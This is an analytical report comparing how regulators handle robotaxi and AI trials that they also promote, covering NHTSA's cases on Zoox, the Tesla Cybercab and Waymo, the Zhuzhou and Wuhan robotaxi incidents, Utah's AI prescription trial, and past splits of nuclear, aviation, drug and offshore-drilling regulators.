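Tesla took the course that Zoox had abandoned and told NHTSA that it had certified its car, the Cybercab, as meeting all applicable standards. The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began carrying passengers in it in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Among other things, NHTSA (2026) wanted to know how far the certification relied on Tesla's deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

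Tesla had a commercial reason not to ask for an exemption. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and an exemption would have limited production, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains. The limit for Zoox is 2,500 vehicles a year.

A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. One concerned a brake standard that requires "a foot control", which Tesla admits the car lacks. The agency also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla has since answered, but its public response is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. The investigation was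 still open in early November.

NHTSA moved faster here than in the Zoox case, where it took about eight months to open its audit query. The agency had probably learned from the earlier case what to look for, and the official who investigated Zoox's certification is reviewing the work on Tesla's. An agency that wanted above all to help the industry could have waited, but NHTSA opened the investigation at an awkward moment for Tesla. The company's shares fell around 6% the next day, though a disappointing company update contributed.

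NHTSA gave Tesla no permission that it would now have to defend. If anything, it has an interest in being firm, because other companies would have little reason to accept the limits and monthly reports that come with an exemption if Tesla could avoid them by certifying its own cars. Its toughness towards Tesla is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat a company it had exempted.

The agency may never have to rule on the Cybercab's brakes. It is rewriting its standards and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles driven only by a computer. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had begun eight such rulemakings within a year, including ones on windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. The existing standards remain in force until the new ones are finished, so NHTSA could still find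 that Tesla broke them. But once the requirement is gone, a long fight over it would seem pointless, and the case could end without a finding, as Zoox's did.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's current robotaxis have ordinary steering wheels and pedals, so the company has not needed the exemptions that Zoox did. NHTSA's concern with Waymo is how its cars drive. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In an incident that NHTSA described in October 2025, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front near children who were getting off.

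NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta schools recorded six more. In one Austin incident, the car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, so the violations were rare per mile, but any of them could have killed a child.

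After the Austin district complained, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo. In the email, which NHTSA published, she asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times the district had named, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It admitted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had sometimes stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. It had already finished installing the new software on 17 November.

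The violations continued, and the NTSB opened its own investigation of incidents involving Austin school buses, including one on 12 January 2026 and another on 14 January, when the bus was on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB lists the school district and Waymo as parties to the investigation and has not yet determined a probable cause.

NHTSA moved to the next stage on 6 November 2026, when it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received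 no citations since March.

Almost ten months passed between the January incidents and the recall query. That looks slow for a danger to children, though NHTSA's first evaluation was open throughout and its staff may have been collecting enough cases to show a pattern. The query's scope is more telling, because it covers Waymo's fix but not whether NHTSA should have tested that fix sooner, which the NTSB is free to examine.

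Since January 2026, NHTSA has also been examining a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school. Waymo reported minor injuries. In November the company issued two further recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

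### Comparing the three cases

| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from NHTSA | Demonstration in 2025, commercial in 2026 | None | None needed |
| Suspected problem | Design broke several standards | Design may break several standards | Software passed stopped buses |
| Vehicles | 64 investigated, up to 2,500 a year now allowed | About 1,000 under investigation | 3,067 recalled, 2,895 under renewed investigation |
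| Latest stage | Commercial exemption runs to July 2028 | Tesla has answered in confidence, no finding yet | Recall query and NTSB investigation both open |

These cases show that the department's enthusiasm for driverless cars has not stopped it from opening investigations into them. NHTSA has opened investigations of all three companies, two of them since Duffy announced the programme. Tesla faces at least three more over its driving software and its crash reports, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026).

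It is much harder to say whether NHTSA treats the company it exempted more leniently than the others. Zoox got the most lenient outcome, but it was also the company that agreed to apply for an exemption, and agencies commonly go easier on companies that cooperate. Waymo's alleged fault endangered children, whereas the complaint about Zoox's design partly concerned equipment that a driverless car may not need. With only one company in each position, nobody can separate the effect of the exemption from these differences.

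Zoox and Tesla would make the best comparison, because both certified a car without manual controls. If NHTSA found that Tesla's Cybercab breaks the same standards and fined Tesla, having not fined Zoox, critics could accuse it of favouring a company it had exempted. NHTSA could answer that Tesla went ahead after seeing what happened to Zoox, which is a fair reason to treat it more harshly.

A serious crash involving a Zoox vehicle under the commercial exemption would be more revealing. NHTSA's investigators would have to decide whether to re-examine the finding that the vehicle was at least as safe as a conventional one, or to look only at what Zoox had done. The NTSB could also examine the finding if it chose to investigate the crash. NHTSA's next Operational Authorization would be informative too, because the agency would have to decide whether to widen, keep or cut back a permission while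 its own staff were still investigating the crash.

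## Development bodies and local governments as judges of their own AI trials

NHTSA's main job is vehicle safety, although it belongs to a department that promotes driverless cars. In many Chinese cities, the office that leads robotaxi trials is mainly responsible for industrial growth. After a collision in Zhuzhou in December 2025 and a mass stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026, local authorities in cities that had welcomed the trials were responsible for finding out what had gone wrong. In a milder version of this arrangement, a Utah office relaxes state rules for AI companies and then studies the results.

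### Who permits robotaxis in a Chinese city

China's national government sets the framework for road trials of intelligent connected vehicles and leaves the details to provinces and cities. According to the industry ministry's (工业和信息化部) consultation draft of the national rules, *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）（征求意见稿）*, provincial and city departments for industry, traffic policing and transport organise the trials, while the three corresponding national ministries run a joint scheme to promote testing.

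Xiamen proposed a typical local arrangement in its 2026 draft rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026). The industry bureau coordinates the daily work, the transport bureau manages commercial services, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle accidents. All three share a duty to advance the industry. The officers who examine a crash would therefore belong to the same joint body as the officials who run the trials.

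Shanghai's police have gone further and jointly issued growth targets for the industry. The targets appear in a January 2026 plan from the city's economy, transport and police authorities, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026). By 2027, the authorities want highly automated vehicles to have carried passengers on more than 6 million trips, 2,000 square kilometres of the city to be open to self-driving vehicles, and the local industry to lead the world. Biber's work on American agencies suggests that such easily counted targets could crowd out careful permitting.

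Shanghai's transport commission (上海市交通委员会) also routinely reviews its own decisions. Under its 2022 rules, *上海市智能网联汽车示范运营实施细则*, it arranges the check of a company's safety declaration, issues the notice that lets the company operate, and then evaluates the service.

Some cities give a formal role to development zones, whose management committees exist largely to attract investment. In Chongqing, *重庆市智能网联汽车道路测试与应用实施细则（试行）* (重庆市经济和信息化委员会, 2022) places the committees of zones that host trials in the group that manages road testing. Wuhan issued a regulation to promote the development of intelligent connected vehicles, as reported in *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development* (Amara, 2024). It took effect in March 2025, a year before the stoppage.

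Cities also compete for prestige. The Wire China reported that some want to be seen as leaders in robotaxis. A safety operator on a self-driving bus in Luohu, a district of Shenzhen, told the magazine that the service was meant to showcase Luohu as a technology hub. A passenger riding with her young daughter said, "If the government has approved it, surely its safety is guaranteed." A city would lose some of that trust if it publicly said its own approval had been careless.

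These governments also have interests besides growth. When Baidu, the Chinese search company, undercut human drivers' fares in Wuhan in 2024, taxi drivers protested and the city reduced its support for the service. A run of crashes would also make the ordinary work of traffic police and transport officials harder. These officials can object through the joint bodies, but outsiders cannot see whether they do.

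### The Zhuzhou collision

Hello, a Shanghai company best known for shared bicycles, entered the robotaxi business in June 2025, in a venture with the payments company Ant Group and the battery maker CATL. Two months later it began trials in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. Zhang reports in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* that 20 to 30 cars ran each day on permitted roads and that remote staff could take over at any time.

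A passenger told reporters that on 28 November one of the cars hit another vehicle and drove on for about 200 metres to its destination. Zhou and Lin point out in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that Chinese traffic law requires drivers to stop immediately after a collision. Customer service told the passenger that a safety operator had intervened, but she had noticed no sign of it.

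Eight days later, on the morning of 6 December, a Hello robotaxi ran over two pedestrians at a crosswalk. Police officers and passers-by lifted the car to free one of them. A hospital confirmed to local media that both went into intensive care. An industry insider told Caixin that the crash might be the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury (*Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash*, 2025).

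Accounts differ on who stopped the service. Hello's customer service said the company had suspended it, while The Wire China wrote that the authorities had. The company probably made at least part of the decision, because its app also rejected bookings in Liyang, its other trial city, where no crash had been reported. A worker on Zhuzhou's public hotline later said there was no date for the service to resume.

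The traffic police responded to the crash and were responsible for deciding who was at fault. Hello said it was cooperating with the authorities. By 11 December the authorities had issued no accident report, and The Wire China still described the cause as unclear early in 2026. A year after the crash, no official finding appears to have been published. The police may have given a decision only to the people involved, but that would not tell other cities what went wrong.

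The only public explanations come mostly from anonymous sources. One told The Wire China that street cleaning had left the road wet and the car could not stop in time. Residents told Zhou and Lin much the same about the roads. If they were right, the inquiry would also have to examine the cleaning, which in most cities is the local government's responsibility. The Wire China's source also blamed Hello for rushing, saying it had bought cars from Baidu without having the data and experience to run them safely. A former employee told Zhou and Lin that the team relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology.

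That criticism applies to the permission as much as to the company. Hello had been in the business for about two months when it was allowed to start. By August its cars had driven a little over 70,000 kilometres without an accident, which is very little evidence of safety. If they really had an accident every 23,000 kilometres on average, they would still have had about a 5% chance of driving that far without one:

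P(no accident) = e^(−70,000 / 23,000) ≈ 5%.

A reviewer of the permission would want to know what else the city had asked for, and whether anyone in local government knew about the November collision before the December one. Zhou and Lin and Zhang both reported on the crash in some detail without naming the office that had approved the trial. In Liyang, the industry, police and transport offices jointly issued their trial rules, 溧阳市工业和信息化局's *溧阳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）* (2025), and wrote in them that one aim was to speed up the industry's growth.

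One lawyer told Zhou and Lin that who had to pay in the Zhuzhou case would depend on the police finding, and that proving a supplier knowingly provided defective technology would require internal data that outsiders rarely get. Another lawyer argued that Hello must bear civil liability first, whether the fault lay in the system, the algorithm or the management. Such a rule helps victims because they needn't prove what failed, but it also means a case can end in compensation without an explanation of the failure.

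### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, ran its largest driverless operation in Wuhan, across 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars began stopping in the middle of the road, and Chinese media counted more than 100 of them. The traffic police said the passengers had got out safely, nobody was injured, and the first assessment pointed to a system malfunction (Cheng, 2026, *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*). The exact cause was still under investigation.

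Two days after the stoppage, staff at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities had begun investigating the root cause. They also said the city would publish the conclusions and the repairs in an official notice, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a reprint of a Chinese newspaper article. Zhuzhou's government is not known to have promised as much.

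National officials then stepped in. Much of what is known about their response comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* and The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported pause in permits. The order to local authorities is on the record in the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026).

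| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Apollo Go stops taking rides anywhere in Wuhan | Its customer service |
| 2 April | Wuhan promises to publish its findings | Transport bureau staff |
| 14 April | Three ministries tell local authorities to assess themselves and correct problems | Official notice |
| April | The government pauses new permits for highly automated vehicles | Unnamed sources |
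| Late June | An industry-wide safety review ends | Unnamed sources |
| July | Permits resume in some cities | Unnamed sources, and a company's announcement of its own permit |
| Early August | Apollo Go takes rides again in parts of Wuhan | Riders' posts |

Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, and Baidu still had not when FintecDaily published its article in September. The transport bureau does not appear to have published the conclusions it promised. Some cars returned in July with safety drivers inside. When rides resumed, they were mostly in outlying districts, including the city's development zone, and some users waited a long time for a car.

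In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a 凤凰网 commentary on the hundred days since the stoppage, gave an unofficial explanation. It said the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, so their software stopped them where they were. It also described rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for nearly two hours on an elevated road, with emergency buttons that brought no effective help.

Stopping is sensible for one car that has lost its connection but not for a hundred at once on busy ring roads, because each stopped car becomes an obstacle and the company has too few people to retrieve them all. If the commentary was right about the cause, the failure came partly from the size of the fleet Wuhan had allowed. Testing cars one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

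Wuhan also had a warning before the 2026 failure. FintecDaily reported that several Apollo Go cars stalled and blocked traffic there in July 2024, and that a map fault interrupted the service the following month. Nobody has shown that these failures had the same cause as the later one. But an investigator free to examine the permission would have asked what the city required of Baidu after the first stoppage, and whether it tested what would happen if the whole fleet went offline.

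According to the July commentary, a draft national standard completed on 16 June requires an automated driving system to handle a lost or unstable connection by itself instead of relying on remote help. The government may have learned this lesson from the Wuhan stoppage, but the industry ministry had put the standard out for comment in February, before the stoppage, so the requirement may predate it. The standard is also for future systems, so people in Wuhan can't learn from it whether Baidu has fixed the cars now on their streets.

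In the meantime, passengers are accepting more of the risk. FintecDaily reported that on 18 August Apollo Go updated its terms to list network failures, power failures and hacking among the known risks that passengers agree to bear when they order a ride.

### A freeze as a substitute for an investigator

The pause in permits partly served the purpose of an independent investigation. The national ministries had not issued Wuhan's permits, so they had less to lose than the city from treating the stoppage as serious. They could also stop every city at once, which avoided the risk that a city pausing alone might lose companies to a rival. The freeze also punished companies and cities elsewhere for a failure in Wuhan, which gave them a reason to care about one another's safety.

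But a freeze does not reveal why the cars stopped. An investigator would have taken the logs from Baidu, established the cause, and judged whether the city should have foreseen it. The ministries instead asked local authorities, which had a conflict of interest, to assess themselves. Officials in Wuhan could truthfully report new monitoring and emergency plans without discussing whether they had let the fleet grow too fast.

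A freeze is also imprecise. It reportedly stopped companies from adding cars, starting new trials or entering new cities, whatever their safety record. Existing services could continue outside Wuhan, and Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally. If other companies' cars had the same weakness, the freeze kept the problem from growing but left the cars already in service on the road.

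The end of a freeze does not prove that the danger has passed. Regulators had also paused approvals in late 2024, after the taxi drivers' protests in Wuhan, so their reasons for a freeze may have as much to do with public anger as with safety. In July 2026 Bloomberg interpreted the return of permits partly as a sign that the government was again prioritizing advanced technology in its competition with the United States. The ministries also have a promotional mandate under the national testing scheme.

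The competition resumed within weeks of the end of the national review, when Shenzhen lowered its barriers to entry and amended its rules to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. On 21 July, Momenta, a Chinese maker of driving software, announced a permit to test there, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). By October, the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). On 1 December, almost a year after the Zhuzhou collision, Monika (2026), in *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, reported new test permits in Changsha, the capital of the province that includes Zhuzhou.

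Yang Yongping of the research firm EqualOcean told The Wire China that enthusiasm for robotaxis had cooled in smaller cities after the Zhuzhou crash, and that local governments might choose their partners more carefully. A city that wants prestige from robotaxis has good reason to avoid companies that might embarrass it. That concern for prestige makes careless permits less likely in future, but it also makes an embarrassing finding about a past permit more damaging for the city to publish.

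### Utah's AI office

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, within the state's Department of Commerce. Unlike a Chinese development zone, the department mainly regulates businesses and professions. But under the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, the office's trial programme is meant both to study the risks and benefits of AI and to encourage its development in the state, and these purposes can conflict. The office can sign an agreement with a company and the relevant state agencies to relax rules or reduce penalties for a limited time.

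In January 2026 the state and Doctronic, a health start-up, announced a trial in which the company's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The trial excludes some riskier drugs, including those for pain and attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system operated without their review.

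Whether 250 is enough depends on how rare the dangerous errors are. If the system made one in every 100 renewals, the doctors would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If it made one in every 1,000, they would have only a 22% chance:

P(at least one error in 250) = 1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%.

A rarer error could still hurt many people once the system handled thousands of renewals. An investigator of such an injury should therefore ask whether there were too few checks, as well as whether the software failed.

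Under the 2024 act, the company must report to the office any incidents that harm consumers, and the office can remove the company from the programme. The office would then be judging the results of an agreement it had negotiated. The state division that licenses doctors and pharmacists could provide medical expertise, but it belongs to the same department as the office. The office also writes the annual report to legislators on the programme's findings.

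The best argument for Utah's arrangement is that the office runs trials to learn from them. It can present a failed trial as a useful result and recommend stricter rules, whereas a failed trial in Shanghai would make officials miss a target. The office can also change course more easily under a short agreement than under a permanent permit. These features should weaken the conflict of interest, though probably not remove it, because a patient's injury would reflect badly on the office even if it learned a lot from the trial.

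### Comparing the arrangements

| Case | Promoter | Permitting authority | Investigator | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuzhou | City industry officials, under the national scheme | City industry, police and transport offices, under the national scheme | Traffic police | None apparent |
| Wuhan | City government, under its 2025 regulation | City industry, police and transport offices, under the national scheme | Traffic police and city transport bureau, with self-assessments ordered by the ministries | A first assessment of "system malfunction", but no final report apparent |
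| Utah prescription trial | AI policy office | AI policy office, with the relevant state agencies | AI policy office receives reports of harm | Annual programme report to legislators |

The Chinese cases fit the theory that an authority with a conflict of interest avoids discussing its own permission, but they are weaker evidence than they look. After the crash in Tempe, readers could compare the Arizona governor's statements with the NTSB's findings. No independent body published anything about Zhuzhou or Wuhan, so nobody can tell whether the permissions were at fault. The national ministries, which had not issued the local permits, did not publish their industry-wide review either, so a general habit of official secrecy would explain the silence just as well as a conflict of interest does.

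## Agencies that were split and agencies that were not

After a failure, several governments have taken the job of promoting an industry away from the agency that regulated it. Others considered this and decided against it. These histories allow a before-and-after comparison that the Zhuzhou and Wuhan cases don't, but most of the reforms dealt only with the promotional mandate, and the regulator usually went on issuing permissions and investigating what went wrong under them.

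### Nuclear power in the United States

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether those stations were safe. Critics accused it for years of regulating too weakly to prevent a meltdown, as the public policy scholar Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail*. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its own scientists questioned its rules for emergency cooling. Congress split the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 without waiting for a disaster. It acted partly to answer the critics and partly because, after the 1973 oil embargo, the White House wanted an agency devoted to developing energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the development work soon ended up in the new Department of Energy.

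Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported in October 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This is not very surprising, since much of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

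The NRC could still be lenient long after that generation had left. In late 2001 its staff suspected dangerous cracks at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and wanted it to shut for inspection by the end of December, but they let it run until mid-February. Workers later found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The split had freed the regulator from promoting nuclear power 27 years earlier, but it had not removed every reason to go easy on a company.

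Still, no American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, and developers have complained more about slow, expensive reviews than about lax ones. Congress sided with them in 2024, when it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to overhaul its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. The NRC still does not promote nuclear power as the AEC did, but it now has to consider the industry's growth as well as safety.

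A second presidential order, signed on the same day in May, bypasses the NRC. The Energy Department can authorise reactors under its own control without an NRC licence, and Trump told it to use this power for test reactors that private companies would build outside the national laboratories. The order set a goal for at least three reactors to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the reactors and shown the new rules to the companies but not to the public.

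For these reactors, the department again combines roles that Congress separated in 1974. It promotes nuclear power, picks the companies and authorises the reactors, and its officials ordinarily appoint the boards that investigate serious accidents at its sites. The department can argue that test reactors exist to reveal problems and that it has long experience of running them. But Trump told the NRC to create a fast route for designs the department has tested. If the NRC relies on the department's review, much as the CPUC relied on the DMV's judgment that Cruise's cars were safe, a mistake in that review could carry over into commercial licences.

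### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. That summer several power companies disclosed that NISA had asked them to get supporters to attend public meetings on nuclear power. Recruiting supporters is hard to explain except as promotion of the industry, whereas lenient oversight can also result from overwork or timidity.

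After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament set up an investigation commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, that didn't answer to the nuclear regulator, NISA, or to the ministry NISA belonged to. The commission reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but NISA had not made TEPCO fix this. The commission examined the plant's permission to operate as well as TEPCO's conduct, and warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

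The government acted before the commission finished. By August 2011, Carrigan notes, the minister handling the crisis had announced that a new agency under the Environment Ministry would take over nuclear safety. The agency opened in September 2012 as the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission whose appointments need parliament's consent.

The NRA has been tougher. It issued stricter standards in 2013 and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault underneath it. The NRA appears to be the clearest success among the splits. But public opinion changed at the same time, and a regulator still inside the old ministry might also have become strict after three meltdowns. Japan has also run far fewer reactors since 2011, so the NRA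 has had fewer chances to fail.

### Deleting a duty from the FAA's statute

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and oversees airlines, and from its creation in 1958 it also had to promote civil aviation. On 11 May 1996, a jet operated by the low-cost airline ValuJet crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, promptly assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but the FAA grounded the airline a month later.

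That autumn Congress removed promotion from the FAA's general duties and made safety its highest priority, but kept a milder instruction to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address any public perception of a conflict and did not intend the FAA to change its organisation or functions. No staff moved to another agency, so this reform shows what new wording can achieve by itself.

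The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and also decided whether the plane could keep flying after one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. FAA analysts estimated after the crash that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346.

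FAA officials may honestly have believed that the instructions would be enough for a few months. But they were also deciding whether to withdraw their own approval of the aircraft, and the 1996 law had not addressed that conflict. The House transportation committee's investigators (2020) blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, along with Boeing's errors and secrecy.

### The FAA's space-launch office

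Congress left another promotional mandate in the FAA. The Transportation Department moved its space-launch office into the agency in 1995, and the law still requires that office to license launches and to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private space activity. The office can investigate failed launches itself or let the launch company do so under its supervision.

The FAA counted 433 launches from 2000 to mid-January 2023, of which 50, about 12%, ended in mishaps, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023). The FAA was the lead agency for all but one, SpaceNews reported. The NTSB led the investigation of the exception, the 2014 breakup of the passenger spacecraft SpaceShipTwo, which killed a crew member. In the other 49 cases, the FAA chose to have the operator investigate its own failure. A company must submit an investigation plan to get a licence, but it can choose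 the investigative steps that suit it.

FAA officials had practical reasons for letting launch operators investigate their own mishaps. Operators know their vehicles best, and the agency lacked the staff to master so many different rockets. Officials told auditors that doing the work in-house would have taken 10 to 20 times longer, according to Space.com's *FAA's launch mishap investigations need a rethink, government report finds*. The office aims to protect bystanders, not to ensure that missions succeed, and none of the 50 mishaps killed or seriously injured a member of the public. Most of the people the GAO interviewed supported the process, though some doubted that operators could investigate themselves credibly.

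The auditors objected mainly that the FAA could not show that its approach worked. It had no criteria for deciding when a company should lead an investigation, and it had never evaluated the process. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Wants FAA To Improve How It Investigates Space Launch Mishaps* quotes officials conceding that there was "no particular reason" for this. The FAA finished an evaluation in September 2025, which satisfied the GAO, but it had still not supplied the criteria.

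Since 2020 the FAA has also let companies fly again before an investigation ends, provided that safety-critical systems were not at fault and some other conditions are met. In January 2025 a Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, broke up and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA cleared SpaceX to launch the next one in March, while the company's investigation was still open. That rocket also broke up, and airports in Florida had to hold flights. Nobody was hurt, and test rockets often fail. But both flights scattered debris where aircraft fly, and SpaceX's investigators had little reason to ask whether the FAA should have approved them.

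### The drug-safety body that Congress refused

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines and monitors them afterwards. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug-safety office, later estimated with colleagues that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

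That November, Graham told a Senate committee that the office that approved drugs also decided what to do when they turned out to be dangerous. He said the office tended to deny problems with drugs because it had approved them. The safety office could only advise the approving office. Graham was complaining more about self-review than about promotion, so his example is closer to the problem with AI permits than the nuclear cases are.

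In 2005 Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate drug-safety centre inside the FDA that would report directly to its commissioner. Opponents argued that nobody can judge a drug's risks without weighing its benefits, and that the people who reviewed the drug know both best. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, recommended that the FDA's drug-review and drug-safety offices share authority over safety decisions after approval. Congress did not create the separate centre, but a 2007 law gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes, which it had previously had to negotiate with manufacturers.

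Some studies suggested that the diabetes drug Avandia caused heart attacks. In 2010 the head of the FDA's safety office recommended withdrawing it, and the head of the new-drugs office recommended keeping it. The FDA kept it on sale under severe restrictions, then lifted most of them in 2013 after a re-examination of the main trial found no increased risk of heart attack. An independent safety centre would probably have banned the drug, which now looks less dangerous than it did in 2010. Graham had been right about Vioxx, but people whose only job is to find harm will sometimes overestimate it. The disagreement within the FDA was also useful because it produced two written opinions that outsiders could compare.

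### Offshore drilling, combined and split again

The United States has gone back and forth between these structures in regulating offshore oil. Before 1982 two bureaus of the Interior Department shared the work, duplicating some tasks and overlooking others. One of them, the US Geological Survey, was failing to collect several hundred million dollars a year in royalties. Interior Secretary James Watt therefore created the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue.

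On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing several million barrels of oil. Investigators had already found that some revenue staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had accepted gifts from oil companies, and a report in May 2010 described hunting trips and sports tickets for staff in a Louisiana inspection office. Agency scientists told reporters that managers overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS because its three missions conflicted. By October 2011 one bureau leased the seabed, another enforced safety and a separate office collected revenue.

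In the dissertation that became the book, Carrigan (2012) disputes that MMS failed because of its combined missions. He examines the two supposed conflicts separately.

His evidence on revenue is strong. The revenue division worked mostly from Colorado, with different staff and computer systems from the offshore division, which was based mainly in Louisiana. Congress criticised revenue collection more than any other part of MMS, though it should have done well if inspectors had gone easy on companies to raise revenue. The offshore division made revenue collection harder by not passing on production data. The two divisions also competed for money. Before 1997, each extra dollar in the revenue division's yearly budget was associated with about two dollars less for the offshore division.

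Critics also attacked a 1997 arrangement under which MMS kept some of the rent companies paid on their leases. But the rent came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so an agency that wanted more of it had a reason to approve drilling slowly. Congress also fixed the amount in advance. The extra money helped reverse years of cuts to offshore regulation.

The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, because the same division did both and its staff worked closely together. Carrigan accepts that this made it possible for leasing to crowd out safety. But he argues that presidents, Congress and the public decided which took priority. From the mid-1990s they wanted more domestic oil, and MMS responded to that pressure. In his view, a separate safety agency would have faced the same demands.

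That argument leaves open the possibility that structure and politics both caused the failure. According to a sympathetic review from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, where Carrigan has worked, the pressure was effective largely because MMS's structure linked the two missions so tightly. A politician who wants more drilling can press a combined agency to sell more leases without mentioning safety. If a separate agency handles safety, the same politician has to ask for weaker inspection, which is harder to do in public.

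### Two inquiries into the Deepwater Horizon

Both the permitting authority and an independent commission investigated the spill, which allows a rare comparison. MMS's successor ran one official inquiry jointly with the Coast Guard. In September 2011 the joint panel blamed BP, which had leased the rig, and BP's contractors. The panel found no evidence that MMS's rules had caused the blowout, but said stronger rules might have made it less likely.

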